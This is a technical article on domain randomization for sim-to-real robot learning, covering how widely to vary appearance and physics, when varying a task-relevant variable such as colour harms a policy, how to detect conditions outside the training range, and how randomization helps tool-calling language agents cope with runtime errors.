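- Cube colours: shifting the hue by up to 5 percent of the colour circle, and saturation and brightness by up to 10 percent, worked best. With larger shifts, the network confused the cubes.
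- Camera: they settled on shifts of up to 10 centimetres and about 3 degrees, plus a 1-degree change in the field of view. Some variation covered calibration errors, but too much made the network less accurate.

Random textures alone reduced the average error from 7.55 to 2.52 centimetres. Adding random lighting left it about the same, at 2.66, but also varying the cube colours reduced it to 1.62, and varying the camera reduced it to 1.33. Ordinary image changes, such as shifts in contrast, brought it down to 0.95. Using 100,000 training images instead of 20,000 roughly halved the error to 0.48, although the researchers didn't test whether more unvaried images would have helped as much.

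They then used the same ranges to train policies for seven tasks, including stacking cubes and straightening a rope, and these policies succeeded in 93 percent of real trials. In simulation without randomization, the policies succeeded 98.3 percent of the time. The wide visual ranges can therefore have lowered that simulation success rate by at most 1.7 percentage points, because no policy can exceed 100 percent. They might still have made the policies slower or less precise, which a success rate doesn't measure.

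### Why appearance can be cheap and dynamics dear

Wall colour is a nuisance variable, so a single policy can be the best one in every room. Widening the range of colours then doesn't make the policy worse, provided the designer has enough data and computation to teach the network to ignore the wall. Friction is usually a task variable, so a policy trained on a wide range has to compromise or spend time finding out how slippery the surface is. A mistake during that time can affect everything that follows, for example by making a humanoid fall.

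Widening a parameter's range has little downside if the policy can safely ignore the parameter or quickly observe it. This distinction doesn't exactly match the one between visual and physical parameters. For example, the policy needs the cubes' colours to pick the right one, while a camera can show the table's height before the arm moves.

### What still separates the two camps

The two camps agree on much when the policy has memory and the ranges widen gradually. OpenAI started its ranges from calibrated values, and Lee recommends measuring the important dynamics before randomizing. Both approaches allow for errors left after measurement, and neither gives much reason to keep the range of wall colours narrow. The camps disagree about how far to widen a parameter such as friction or motor strength after it has been measured. Lee would stop at the plausible remaining uncertainty. OpenAI went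 much further because it expected variety itself to produce a more adaptable policy.

None of the experiments so far settles this. Sobanbabu and colleagues did not try wide ranges around their corrected values, and OpenAI's policies with the widest ranges had also trained the longest.

A decisive experiment would start by measuring one robot carefully. Researchers would then train policies with memory on ranges centred on the measured values and one, three and ten times as wide as the measurement error. For each width, they would try both a fixed range and gradual widening, and repeat the training several times, continuing each run until performance levelled off. They would also train one policy only on the measured values and another that receives the true parameters as an extra input. Comparing the policies in simulation could then separate the different ways a wider range reduces performance.

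| Comparison | Cost it measures |
|---|---|
| Policy that receives the parameters, against the specialist | harder training over many conditions |
| Policy with memory, against the one that receives the parameters | caution, and the time spent inferring |
| Training needed before each policy levels off | computation |

The final tests would use the real robot, first just after it was measured and again after months of wear and a motor replacement. If the widest policy matched the narrow one on the fresh robot and beat it on the worn one, the extra width would be worth the extra computation. If the widest policy still trailed on the fresh robot after training had levelled off, and measuring the robot again after the repair restored the narrow policy's lead, it would be better to keep the ranges narrow and remeasure the robot whenever it changed.

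## When the designer varies something the task depends on

The dispute about how widely to vary a parameter assumes that it should vary at all. Some roboticists vary everything and expect the policy to learn to ignore the parameters that don't matter and infer the ones that do. Others vary only nuisance variables, so the designer must distinguish these from task variables in advance. If the designer gets this wrong, the policy learns to ignore something it needs, and more training won't correct this.

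### Two kinds of harmful variation

Varying a parameter does harm in two situations:

- The right action depends on the parameter, and the policy can neither see its value nor infer it from experience.
- The variation changes which action deserves the reward, but the reward function stays the same.

In the first situation, the difference between two returns measures the harm:

loss = E[ max over π of J(π, ξ) ] − max over π of E[ J(π, ξ) ]

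The first term uses the best policy for each value of the parameter, and the second uses one policy for all of them. The loss is zero for a nuisance variable, small for a parameter the policy can quickly infer, and largest when different values require opposite actions.

A loss can be justified if real machines differ in a way that no sensor can detect, because the policy has to work despite the difference. The designer makes a mistake when the value is known or visible on the real robot but is withheld from the policy during training.

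### A cart with reversed wiring

Suppose that a cart's error follows

x′ = 1.6·x + b·u

where b is 1 if the motor is wired correctly and −1 if someone has swapped its leads, so that every correction pushes the wrong way. The designer draws b as 1 or −1 with equal probability and hides it from the controller.

With u = −k·x, each step multiplies the error by 1.6 − k when b = 1 and by 1.6 + k when b = −1. The error dies out in the first case only if k is between 0.6 and 2.6, and in the second only if k is between −2.6 and −0.6. No fixed gain does both. Starting from x = 1, the mean squared error after one step is

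½·(1.6 − k)² + ½·(1.6 + k)² = 2.56 + k²

which is smallest when k = 0. The best fixed gain therefore makes no correction at all, and the error grows to 110 times its initial size in ten steps.

| Controller | Error after one step, b = 1 | Error after one step, b = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed gain of 1.6 | 0 | 3.2 |
| Fixed gain of 0, the best on average | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Gain of 1.6·b, with b revealed | 0 | 0 |

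Revealing b to the controller removes the problem completely, and giving the controller memory nearly does. A controller with memory can apply a small test correction of −0.1, see whether the error becomes 1.5 or 1.7, work out b, and remove the error at the next step. The test correction must be nonzero, because a correction of 0 provides no information about b. The simplest repair is to check the wiring before training and fix b at 1.

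### A red ball among recoloured balls

Mozifian and colleagues give the example of an arm that has to reach a red goal. If the software changes the goal's colour, the image no longer matches the reward.

Suppose a red ball and a blue ball of the same size lie at random positions on a table, and the arm has to touch the red one. It earns 1 for touching the right ball, −2 for the wrong one and 0 for staying still. Now the software gives both balls random colours, but the target is still the ball that was originally red. The image no longer contains any information about which ball is the target, so reaching for either one earns −0.5 on average. The best policy is to stay still wherever the target is, like the cart controller with a gain of 0.

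The second kind of harm occurs if the software merely swaps the two colours in some episodes. After a swap, "the red ball" refers to the other ball, but the reward function still rewards the original one.

| Episodes with swapped colours | Rewarded touches when reaching for red | Rewarded touches when reaching for blue | Ball that the more successful policy touches on a real table |
|---|---|---|---|
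| 0% | 100% | 0% | red |
| 25% | 75% | 25% | red |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | either |
| 75% | 25% | 75% | blue |

The more successful policies in the second and fourth rows both score 75 percent in training, but on the real table one always touches the correct ball and the other never does.

Leaving the balls out of the recolouring fixes both versions, and the table, walls and robot can still take any colour. Alternatively, the software can choose the colours first and then reward whichever ball is red, as Jakobi changed the correct turn to match the lamp. Both fixes are easy in a simulator because it stores the identity of every object. They are harder with image augmentation, which alters images after a camera or renderer has produced them and often changes every pixel in the same way.

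### A robot arm that stopped using colour

Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) measured almost exactly this case in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*. To protect robots against coloured spotlights, they trained SmolVLA, a vision-language-action model, on images with random changes in saturation, brightness, contrast, sharpness and hue, which could shift anywhere on the colour circle. Another version had the same changes but kept the hue fixed. The real arm then had to pick up a red or a blue ball, as instructed, in 80 attempts per condition.

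| Training images | Success in normal light | Failures with the wrong ball | Success under a spotlight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 78.8% | 2 of 17 | 21.3% |
| Everything varied, including hue | 48.8% | 37 of 41 | 37.5% |
| Everything varied except hue | 95.0% | 0 of 4 | 88.8% |

After training with random hues, the robot succeeded with the right ball 39 times and grasped the wrong one 37 times, about what chance would produce. The software had shifted the hue of the whole image, so an object of known colour could in principle have revealed the shift, but the network evidently didn't learn to use such a cue.

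With the hue fixed, the policy was also much more robust to the spotlight. Its training still included some images with almost no colour, because saturation could fall to zero. But these images were rare, and a policy can detect that an image is grey, whereas a ball with a shifted hue looks like an ordinary ball of another colour.

A second model, π0.5, confused the balls even after training on unaltered images, with 38 successes and 35 wrong grasps. Keeping the hue constant barely helped. Watanabe and colleagues suspect that the model's earlier training was responsible, so when a policy ignores colour, randomization is not necessarily the cause.

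### Augmentations that help one task and hurt another

Random hues were the right choice in another experiment, reported in *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions* (Ilse, Tomczak and Forré, 2020). It used the coloured digits described earlier, where colour predicts the answer in training but is misleading in the test. Varying hue and position raised test accuracy from 17.1 to 74.1 percent.

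They treat augmentation as a simulated intervention. Altering the finished image should have the same effect as altering a feature of the surroundings before the camera took the picture, and should leave features caused by the correct label untouched. An augmentation that breaks this condition can destroy information the task depends on. To show this, they trained networks with a whole list of augmentations at once, including rotations, flips and colour changes.

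| Images | Accuracy with selected augmentations | Accuracy with all of them |
|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits | 95.9% | 70.5% |
| Coloured digits | 74.1% | 65.4% |
| Photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches | 74.9% | 58.8% |

Random rotation was the best choice for the rotated digits, but on its own it drastically reduced performance on the last set, which shows animals, people, houses and guitars. The label stays correct when a dog is rotated, but the network can no longer use the fact that dogs are usually upright, so it is not enough to check that an augmentation preserves the label.

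Ilse and colleagues train a network to recognize which environment an image comes from, then choose the augmentations that make this hardest. The rule worked on all three sets, but it only measures what an augmentation removes, so an augmentation that turned every image black would get a perfect score.

Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues (2020) tested eight augmentations on 16 video games in *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained policies on 200 levels of each game and tested them on new levels. Cropping worked best for half the games, but the researchers could not reliably predict the best augmentation for the others by intuition. Ninja and Jumper look similar, yet random colour changes worked best for Ninja and a randomly weighted image filter for Jumper. They also point out that mirroring an image reverses the rewards for moving left and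 right. A policy trained on mirrored images with the original rewards has the same problem as the cart controller that doesn't know b.

Some of the harm came from the learning algorithm. In three games, feeding greyscale or randomly filtered images directly into training gave much worse results than no augmentation. The policy had chosen its actions from the original images, so updates computed from altered ones were wrong. Raileanu and colleagues instead computed the main update from the originals and penalized the policy for responding differently to the altered versions. With the same augmentations, this did about as well as ordinary training or better. So a bad result from randomizing a parameter doesn't prove that the task depends on it.

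They also let an algorithm choose the augmentation during training. Before each update, it picks the augmentation f with the highest value of

recent average return with f + c·√( log t / N(f) )

where t counts the updates, N(f) is how often it has already picked f, and c sets how much it explores. The second term favours augmentations it has rarely tried.

| Augmentation | Average score on new levels (no augmentation = 100) |
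|---|---|
| Chosen at random for each update | 103.4 |
| Cropping in every game | 132.7 |
| The best one for each game | 138.1 |
| Chosen by the algorithm | 139.7 |

The algorithm matched the best fixed choice without anyone having to find that choice first, although cropping everywhere provided most of the gain. Which augmentation works best also depends on the test. In *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025), random filters worked better when the test changed colours, while blending in other photographs worked better when the test changed the background video.

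Another approach alters only the pixels the task doesn't depend on. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method that measures how much changing each pixel affects the policy's decisions, then leaves the influential pixels unaltered. This protects any cue the policy already uses, even a misleading one, but not a useful cue it hasn't learned yet. In *Task-Relevant and Irrelevant Region-Aware Augmentation for Generalizable Vision-Based Imitation Learning* (2026), a study of farm robots, people still mark the relevant regions using their knowledge of the task.

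### Guaranteed to give the same wrong answer

A classifier can provably ignore a change and still be wrong. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) examines a handwritten-digit classifier. For 87 percent of test images, it provably keeps giving the correct label when every pixel's brightness changes by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

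That range is wide enough to turn some digits into others. The researchers altered 100 images within the limit to try to make people read a different digit. An automatic method succeeded 37 percent of the time, and changes made by hand succeeded 88 percent of the time. Although the network's guarantee held, it agreed with people on only 60 percent of the automatic images and 12 percent of the handmade ones, because the correct answer had changed.

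Jacobsen, Behrmann and Papernot (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, had already found that networks trained to resist small changes were more vulnerable to such images than ordinary networks were. In both studies, the researchers searched for the harmful changes. Random noise would almost never turn a 3 into a 5, so the results don't indicate how often a randomized robot would meet this problem.

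Tramèr and colleagues also prove that no simple measure of "small change" can prevent it. If a measure always placed images with the same label closer together than images with different labels, comparing a new image with one example of each digit would always identify it correctly. Constructing such a measure is therefore as hard as solving the whole task. Robot designers have an easier job because the simulator already stores which ball is the target, and they only need to sort a list of parameters rather than every possible image.

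### Cars without roads

Even when each parameter has a sensible range, the combination can destroy a useful cue. In *Structured Domain Randomization*, Prakash, Boochoon and colleagues (2018) trained a network to find cars in street photographs. Ordinary randomization scatters cars and other objects uniformly in front of random pictures. The structured version first picks one of about 20 scenarios, such as a four-lane suburban road, then samples the lighting and the road's curves. It places vehicles in lanes, pedestrians on pavements and houses beside the road.

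Each method produced 25,000 training images. The scores below are average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when the detector finds more of the cars with fewer false alarms.

| Cars included in the test | Uniform scattering | Structured |
|---|---|---|
| Large and clearly visible | 56.7 | 77.3 |
| Also smaller or partly hidden | 38.8 | 65.6 |
| Also heavily hidden | 24.0 | 52.2 |

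A distant car may cover only a few pixels, so the network needs the road to recognize it. Scattering cars uniformly makes the road useless as a cue. More data didn't solve the problem. On a subset of the photographs that included the hardest cars, training on 100,000 images with scattered cars gave a score of 25.6, while training on 1,000 structured images gave 43.7.

The comparison overstates the effect of context, because the scattered cars also had random photographs as textures while the structured ones had realistic paint. But accuracy still fell when Prakash and colleagues kept the structured method and replaced only the surroundings with random pictures. Too much structure also did harm, as the network became worse at detecting parked cars when the researchers placed every car inside a lane.

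An earlier paper by the same group, *Training Deep Networks with Synthetic Data* (2018), used uniform scattering and listed scene structure and heavily textured objects, such as road signs, as future work. Random textures are a problem for road signs because they can remove the information the sign displays, such as a speed limit.

### Implausible combinations

Randomization can break the relationships between physical parameters in the same way. Lee warns that training on the resulting implausible combinations can produce the wrong invariances.

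Suppose a robot lifts solid wooden cubes with sides of 10 to 20 centimetres. At 500 kilograms per cubic metre, they weigh between 0.5 and 4 kilograms. If the designer draws size and mass independently and uniformly from these ranges, a cube's size doesn't help predict its mass in simulation. The best first guess, by mean squared error, is then 2.25 kilograms for every cube, which is four and a half times the mass of the smallest real cube and little more than half that of the largest. Some simulated cubes would also be denser than granite, since a 10-centimetre cube could weigh close to 4 kilograms.

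The designer can fix this by drawing the size and a density between 400 and 600 kilograms per cubic metre, then calculating the mass from them. The policy can then estimate the mass from the camera image to within 20 percent. Lee recommends this kind of dependency between parameters.

Supporters of wide ranges can reply that the robot will discover the mass as soon as it lifts the cube, which is a good answer if a bad first lift does no damage. Drawing size and mass independently may even be right for a warehouse where boxes of any size can be nearly empty. Lee gives no experiment to support the warning. In *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, training with extreme values of gravity, friction and bounciness reduced real-world success, but less than poor image quality did. That test distorted the physics without randomizing it, so there is little direct evidence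 on how much harm implausible combinations do.

### Why training hides the error

The training score may hardly change when a policy ignores something the task depends on. For example, if colour determines the right action in only 4 percent of episodes, and guessing succeeds in half of those, ignoring colour lowers the success rate by 2 percentage points.

Before testing the real arm, Watanabe and colleagues trained policies on LIBERO, a collection of simulated object-handling tasks that rarely require telling identical shapes apart by colour. Training with random hues changed the success rate from 81.2 to 79.4 percent in one group of tasks, from 89.4 to 89.8 in another and from 58.4 to 50.2 in the third. Under the most harmful spotlight, the success rate fell to zero in all three groups for the policy trained on unaltered images, but barely changed for the one trained with random hues. These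 scores made random hues look like a clear improvement.

When the cue matters in every episode, the task may look difficult, and Lee notes that such failures can look like ordinary training instability. An engineer who sees the cart's error growing during training might blame the learning algorithm or add more computation.

Widening the ranges automatically can also miss the error. Tiboni and colleagues ran DORAEMON with a required success rate of 0.5. In a version of the two-ball task that doesn't penalize wrong touches, guessing already meets that rate, so the hue range could grow to include every colour.

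### Tests that expose it

A designer can look for the error in several ways:

1. Remove the suspected cue and see whether the score falls.
2. Change only the cue and see whether the action changes as it should. Swapping the colours of the two balls should send the arm to the other side.
3. Train a second policy that receives the parameter as an extra input. If it does much better, the first policy needed the value and couldn't infer it. For the cart, revealing b lowers the mean squared error from 2.56 to 0.
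4. Compare the policy with one trained for a single value, the test for a compromise described earlier.

Watanabe and colleagues used the first test by showing the simulated policies grey images.

| LIBERO tasks | Unaltered training: colour, then grey | Random hues: colour, then grey |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 81.2%, 0.0% | 79.4%, 80.1% |
| Object | 89.4%, 10.0% | 89.8%, 90.5% |
| LIBERO-10 | 58.4%, 0.0% | 50.2%, 47.8% |

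The policy trained with random hues did equally well on grey images, so it didn't rely on colour, which its ordinary scores hadn't shown. This alone doesn't make the policy bad, since some robots never need colour. The first policy relied on colour too much, failing on grey images in tasks that the other policy could solve without colour. A test that removes a cue therefore has to include situations where the robot's real job requires that cue.

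The third and fourth tests compare training scores, so they can miss a wrong reward. To catch one, someone who can't see the reward can watch episodes from across the range and judge whether the robot did what the instruction asked. Sorting failures by cause also helps. A success rate of 48.8 percent could have many causes, but 37 of the 41 failures involved the wrong ball, which points directly to colour.

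### Can anyone sort the variables reliably?

*Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* provides the best evidence that designers can tell which variables a task depends on. The study left the task objects alone and placed clutter so that it didn't overlap with them. None of the five factors it varied, such as lighting and table height, lowered real-world success on any task. But these variables were fairly easy to classify, and the tasks involved objects with distinctive shapes, such as a hammer and a bell.

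Colour is harder to classify because only some tasks depend on it. *RoboBERT* (2025) deliberately varies colour to reduce the model's reliance on it, because edges, shapes and textures are held to carry more task-relevant information. That may be true of many tasks, but not of picking a red ball from beside a blue one. Even a designer who classifies each parameter correctly 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, would misjudge at least one parameter in about 64 percent of recipes with 20 parameters.

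A convincing test would use the same objects for different tasks, such as sorting balls by colour and sorting them by size. Before training, designers and algorithms would classify each parameter as safe or harmful to vary. Researchers would then train policies with each parameter fixed, varied and hidden from the policy, or varied and revealed to it, and test them on a real robot in situations that require each cue. The classification would be reliable if different designers agreed and harmful variations were rarely labelled as safe, including on tasks not used to develop the method.

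An algorithm that chooses what to vary would also have to reverse its choice about colour when only the task changes. The selection rule of Ilse and colleagues couldn't do this, because it uses the images and their environments but not the correct answers. The method of Raileanu and colleagues could, because it chooses based on the return, but only if the training episodes include enough cases where the correct ball depends on colour.

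## What happens outside the ranges, and can it be noticed?

A designer can sort every listed parameter correctly and still leave something off the list, such as a reflective glass door. Supporters of wide randomization expect that enough variety in training will prepare a policy even for conditions that training never included. Safety engineers don't want to rely on this, and ask for a robot that can detect when it has left its intended conditions.

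### Beyond a range, between ranges and off the list

A robot can leave its training conditions when a parameter takes a value outside its range. It can also leave them when every value is within range but the combination never occurred in training, or when it meets an effect that the simulator has no parameter for.

The cart example illustrates all of these. Let b be the strength of its motor, so that x′ = a·x + b·u, and keep the gain of 1.6. Suppose the designer varies a from 0.8 to 2.4 while holding b at 1, then varies b from 0.6 to 1.4 while holding a at 1.6. In every simulation, the error shrinks by at least 20 percent per step.

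| What is new | The cart | Growth of the error per step |
|---|---|---|
| A value beyond its range | a = 2.7, b = 1 | 10% |
| A combination of permitted values | a = 2.4, b = 0.6 | 44% |
| An effect without a parameter | a = 1.6, b = 1, every correction arrives one step late | about 26% on average, with growing swings |

The late corrections make the error grow at every a from 0.8 to 2.4, so even a cart in the middle of the range fails.

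### A better hand and a worse score

On real machines it is often unclear which of these has happened. For example, in 2019 OpenAI reran its 2018 block-turning policy on its modified hand. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* reports that the policy's average fell from 18.8 successes to 4.0. This drop is about 2.6 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

The hand had mostly improved in the meantime. The team had extended the rubber on the fingertips for a better grip, moved cables inside the fingers, enlarged a wrist pulley and upgraded the parts that keep the tendons taut. The 2018 ranges covered friction up to 30 percent above or below the default, but did not include fingertip shape. OpenAI didn't test the changes one at a time, so the cause could be friction outside its range or an effect the ranges left out.

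OpenAI trained one version of its Rubik's cube vision network on randomized images and another on unrandomized ones, the extreme case of training with no variation.

| Average error | Simulated images | Real images |
|---|---|---|
| Orientation, without randomization | 3.95° | 128.83° |
| Orientation, with randomization | 6.52° | 7.81° |
| Position, without randomization | 3.0 mm | 69.4 mm |
| Position, with randomization | 2.6 mm | 6.5 mm |

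Random guessing would give an average error of about 126 degrees, so the unrandomized network had learned nothing about orientation that transferred to real images. Its score in simulation did not reveal this, and was better than the other network's.

### A safety limit that a tiny error breaks

Simulators that closely match the real machine don't guarantee safety either. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) presents a constructed case where a policy meets a safety limit in every simulator but breaks it in reality, however small the difference between the simulators and reality.

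The robot starts in one state and moves to one of two others, where it stays forever. In the "busy" state, each step earns a reward of 1 and adds 1 to a safety cost, such as wear. In the "idle" state, steps add no reward or cost. The robot's only decision is its first action, A or B. In every simulator, A leads to the busy state with probability ½ + ε and B with probability ½. On the real machine, both probabilities are higher by ε.

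Later costs count for less, by a factor γ per step, so the expected total cost is

cost = γ/(1 − γ) · (probability of the busy state)

The safety limit is the cost at a probability of ½ + ε, which is 4.95 when γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05.

| First action | Cost in every simulator | Cost on the real machine |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.95 | 5.40 |
| B | 4.50 | 4.95 |

1. Only the busy state earns a reward, so training prefers A, which reaches it more often.
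2. A costs exactly 4.95 in every simulator, so training accepts it, whatever weights the designer gives the simulators.
3. On the real machine A costs 5.40 and breaks the limit.
4. B would have met the limit, but training rejects it because it earns less.

The violation equals ε·γ/(1 − γ), or nine times ε here. It shrinks with the simulators' error but never disappears. The construction works because the limit leaves no margin and all the simulators are wrong in the same direction. Training with a limit of 4.50 would have selected B.

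As and colleagues propose a method that adds a margin automatically. At each training step, it tries the same action in several randomized simulators and adds a safety cost proportional to how much the resulting states vary. The policy then avoids situations where the simulators give different results. An error that all the simulators share would not show up as variation, so the safety proof has to assume that the real machine is reasonably close to the simulators and that the added cost is large enough.

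The team tested the method on a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged Unitree Go1. Ordinary domain randomization met the safety limits in simulation but clearly broke them on both robots, while the new method met them in both settings. On the car, the new method also did the task better, because its slower policies overshot the target less. Each policy had only five trials on the car and ten on the Go1, but the pattern was the same on two very different robots.

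### Gloves, a giraffe and broken joints

The best-known evidence for the opposite view comes from OpenAI's robot hand that manipulates a Rubik's Cube. The team put a rubber glove on the hand, tied fingers together, covered the hand and cube with a blanket, and prodded them with a pen and a plush giraffe. The policy still turned faces and flipped the cube several times under each disturbance, but OpenAI did not measure how much worse it performed.

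It is also debatable how far these perturbations were outside the training conditions. A glove changes the friction and shape of the fingers, but ADR had varied the hand's friction widely. Prodding pushes the cube, as random forces did in training. Tying fingers together is a clearer test because none of the listed parameters links one finger to another.

The policy also partly adapted to broken finger joints in simulation, but even when a joint was broken from the start, the hand never did as well as an intact one. Training had included weakened motors, so a broken joint may again be only slightly outside what training covered.

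A policy's tolerance of conditions outside its training doesn't always come from randomization. Xie and colleagues trained walking policies with fixed physics, and these policies coped with modelling errors larger than the ranges an earlier project had used in training. A test of transfer therefore needs a comparison policy trained with less variation, which OpenAI's demonstrations did not include.

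### Random torques as stand-ins for missing physics

Designers can prepare for effects they can't name by disturbing the robot directly. Cha and colleagues show why this can work. Changing a parameter in the equations of motion has the same effect as leaving the parameter alone and adding a suitable torque at the joints. For the cart, with b at 1, the equation can be written as

x′ = 1.6·x + u + (a − 1.6)·x

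Drawing the coefficient *a* from 0.8 to 2.4 is the same as fixing it at 1.6 and adding a push between −0.8·*x* and 0.8·*x*. However wide the range, the push is always proportional to *x*, so it can't imitate a motor that sticks before it starts to move, or gears that flex. A small neural network with random weights can generate a much greater variety of pushes from the robot's state.

Cha and colleagues sampled a new network for each episode of their humanoid's training and compared the resulting policies with two others, one trained on standard parameter ranges and one trained with random forces. These forces were a random bias plus noise and didn't depend on how the robot was moving. The table shows walking speeds in simulation at a commanded 0.8 metres per second, and its last row gives the results of a survival test.

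| Test | Standard ranges | Random forces | Random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal joints | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Joint damping and friction at their training maximum | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Springs added to the joints | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| Soft, rough ground and altered feet: policies still walking after 60 seconds | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

None of the policies had trained with springs. The random networks helped most, but the robot still reached less than half the commanded speed. The added springs have a stiffness of 250 newton-metres per radian, so at a deflection of 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) their torque reaches 50 newton-metres, the limit on disturbances in training. The standard policy was a weak baseline because it walked at only about half the commanded speed with nominal joints.

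In a more convincing comparison, Cha and colleagues tested all the policies on the standard ranges, which vary mass, friction and other properties. The policy trained with random networks succeeded in 99.7 percent of attempts, compared with 94.1 percent for the policy trained on those ranges. The networks had replaced every parameter range except delay during the first policy's training, so that policy had not encountered explicit variations in mass or friction before the test.

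The advantage carried over to the real robot. On a flat but slippery laboratory floor with some unevenness, all three methods worked about equally well. On a gym mat 6 centimetres thick, all the policies trained on standard ranges fell, some of those trained with random forces crossed the mat, and all of those trained with random networks crossed it. This is good evidence that training can prepare a walking robot for mechanical effects that nobody has listed. It provides little evidence about cameras, because joint torques can't reproduce visual effects such as reflections.

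### Why a policy may give no warning

Transfer failures need to be detected. European rules require a driverless vehicle to detect the limits of its operational design domain (ODD), but an ODD mostly lists conditions that sensors can observe, such as rain. A policy trained to ignore a parameter may not react when that parameter leaves its randomization range.

The cart's gain stays at 1.6 whatever a is, so its corrections grow only after the error does. A neural network that has learned to ignore floor texture likewise has similar internal activity on wood and on wet ice. The designer wanted the network to ignore texture, but this is dangerous if texture was the only early sign of poor grip.

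A separate monitor can do better because it checks how the machine responds instead of what the policy does. For the cart, it can estimate a after each step as the controller with memory did, assuming b = 1. If the cart starts at an error of 1, the estimate after the first step is 2.7 for the cart beyond its range, 3.04 for the one with the new combination and 3.2 for the one with late corrections. All three are above 2.4, so the monitor raises an alarm after one step. It would identify a as the cause each time, which is wrong for two of the carts.

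### Choosing a policy before it runs

Some trouble is visible before the robot moves. Leibovich and colleagues wanted to predict which of 60 policies would work best on a real arm that had to grasp a small cube. They had trained the policies with 20 different recipes for randomizing images, three times each. Their method has three steps:

1. Run each policy in simulated scenes that it has not trained on, and record its score.
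2. Fit a statistical model to the policy's internal activity during training, show the policy 100 real images, and compute how probable the model makes the resulting activity. A high probability means that the images look familiar to the policy.
3. Rescale both results to run from 0 to 1 across all the policies, and multiply them.

To check the ranking, they ran every policy on the arm in two rounds, which took about 130 hours. Success rates ranged from 0 to 92 percent. The team tried 225 variants of the method, and in 87 percent of them the combined score ranked the policies better than the simulation score alone. Familiarity helped most when the simulated test was easy. It improved the correlation with real performance by an average of 53 percent when the test scenes had no randomization, but by only 5 percent when they were heavily randomized.

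Using activity from the network's early layers improved the correlation by 38 percent on average, compared with 11 percent for later layers. This may be because later layers have discarded the information the policy has learned to ignore, so unfamiliar images produce activity similar to that of familiar ones.

The method saves robot time, but it only ranks policies, so the best of 60 bad policies would still come first. The study also covered one task and varied only appearance, so it doesn't show whether the method could predict trouble with friction or mass.

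### Alarms while the robot is running

*RAPT* (Munn, Tidd and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for a walking humanoid, the Unitree G1. A network separate from the policy learns from simulation what readings are normal for the joints and other body sensors. Fifty times a second, it uses recent readings to estimate what each reading should be and how much it normally varies. The monitor raises an alarm if any single reading is far more surprising than the most surprising one during calibration, or if the readings are too surprising on average. A simpler check for values outside fixed bounds can run alongside it.

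The team calibrated the monitor on three one-minute runs of the real robot, then tested it on 15 normal runs and 63 with a problem such as a collision, an extra load, a failed motor or a delay.

| Monitor | Problem runs detected | False alarms in normal runs |
|---|---|---|
| New monitor with fixed bounds | 56 of 63 | 1 of 15 |
| New monitor alone | 54 of 63 | 1 of 15 |
| Best earlier method in the comparison | 18 of 63 | 2 of 15 |

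The detection rate of 89 percent is a large improvement. The false-alarm rate is much less certain, because one alarm in 15 runs is compatible with a true rate from below 1 percent to about 32 percent. In simulation, where the team could run thousands of episodes, it set the threshold so that 0.5 percent of normal episodes caused an alarm. The monitor then detected 67 to 75 percent of problems, depending on the task, and would have detected fewer if the threshold had allowed fewer false alarms.

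What counts as normal also depends on the calibration. Munn and colleagues calibrate on the real robot so that constant differences from the simulator don't set off the alarm. If the floor during those three minutes was already more slippery than any in training, the monitor will treat it as normal. Calibrating on simulated runs keeps such differences visible, but it also causes alarms about harmless ones. Both versions detect unusual behaviour, which can occur inside the training ranges and can be absent outside them, so neither measures whether a parameter is within its range.

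An alarm is useful only if the robot has a safe response. The humanoid can stop, fall in a controlled way or try to recover. Yu and Liu (2025), in *Neural Fidelity Calibration for Informative Sim-to-Real Adaptation*, use the alarm to start retraining. Their software uses the robot's recent motion to infer simulator settings that would explain it, plus a correction for effects that no setting can reproduce. It then trains the policy further in the adjusted simulator. They demonstrated this on a wheeled robot driving over snow with a broken axle. The robot has to keep operating long enough to collect the data.

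### Language agents and errors they never practised

A cleaner test of transfer comes from outside robotics. In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) applied domain randomization to language models that call software tools, such as a search service. They disturbed the tasks in 22 ways, including typing errors, duplicate tools, misleading tool names and runtime errors such as tool timeouts. They then trained a small model on examples with 16 of these disturbances and held out all six runtime errors.

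| Model | Correct without disturbance | Correct after a runtime error |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 60.8% | 37.1% |
| Trained on undisturbed examples | 63.8% | 32.3% |
| Trained on disturbed examples, without runtime errors | 64.3% | 41.2% |

The model trained on disturbed examples lost 23.1 percentage points to runtime errors, compared with 31.5 for the model trained on undisturbed examples, so randomization reduced the loss by about 27 percent. However, more than half of the first model's lead under runtime errors exists because training on undisturbed examples made the other model worse at handling these errors than it was before training.

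After a runtime error, the model trained on undisturbed examples gave up without another tool call 380 times. The model trained with randomization did so about 240 times, but made about 34 more wrong calls. These failures suggest that greater persistence transferred, but not a better ability to choose the right call.

Zhou and colleagues also measured the effect of leaving a disturbance out of training. On tasks with misleading tool names and descriptions, the model trained on undisturbed examples was correct 18.8 percent of the time. Training on other disturbances raised this to 23.0 percent, and a training set of the same size that also included misleading names and descriptions raised it to 30.3 percent. Training on other disturbances therefore gave a little over a third of the improvement that came from including the tested one. The result comes from one small model and single-step tasks,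 so the fraction could be quite different for a robot.

### An experiment that could decide it

Roboticists could measure the same fraction on a real machine. Before training, they would list departures from the training conditions: values at set distances beyond a range, combinations that training excludes, and effects without a parameter, such as a flexible joint or a reflective floor. They would train policies on narrow ranges, on wide ranges, and on wide ranges with random torques, then train further policies directly on each departure. If training on wide ranges achieved most of the benefit of direct training, even for effects that random torques cannot reproduce, its supporters would be right to trust it. If it helped only with mechanical effects close to those in training, designers would need to list more conditions and rely on monitors for the rest.

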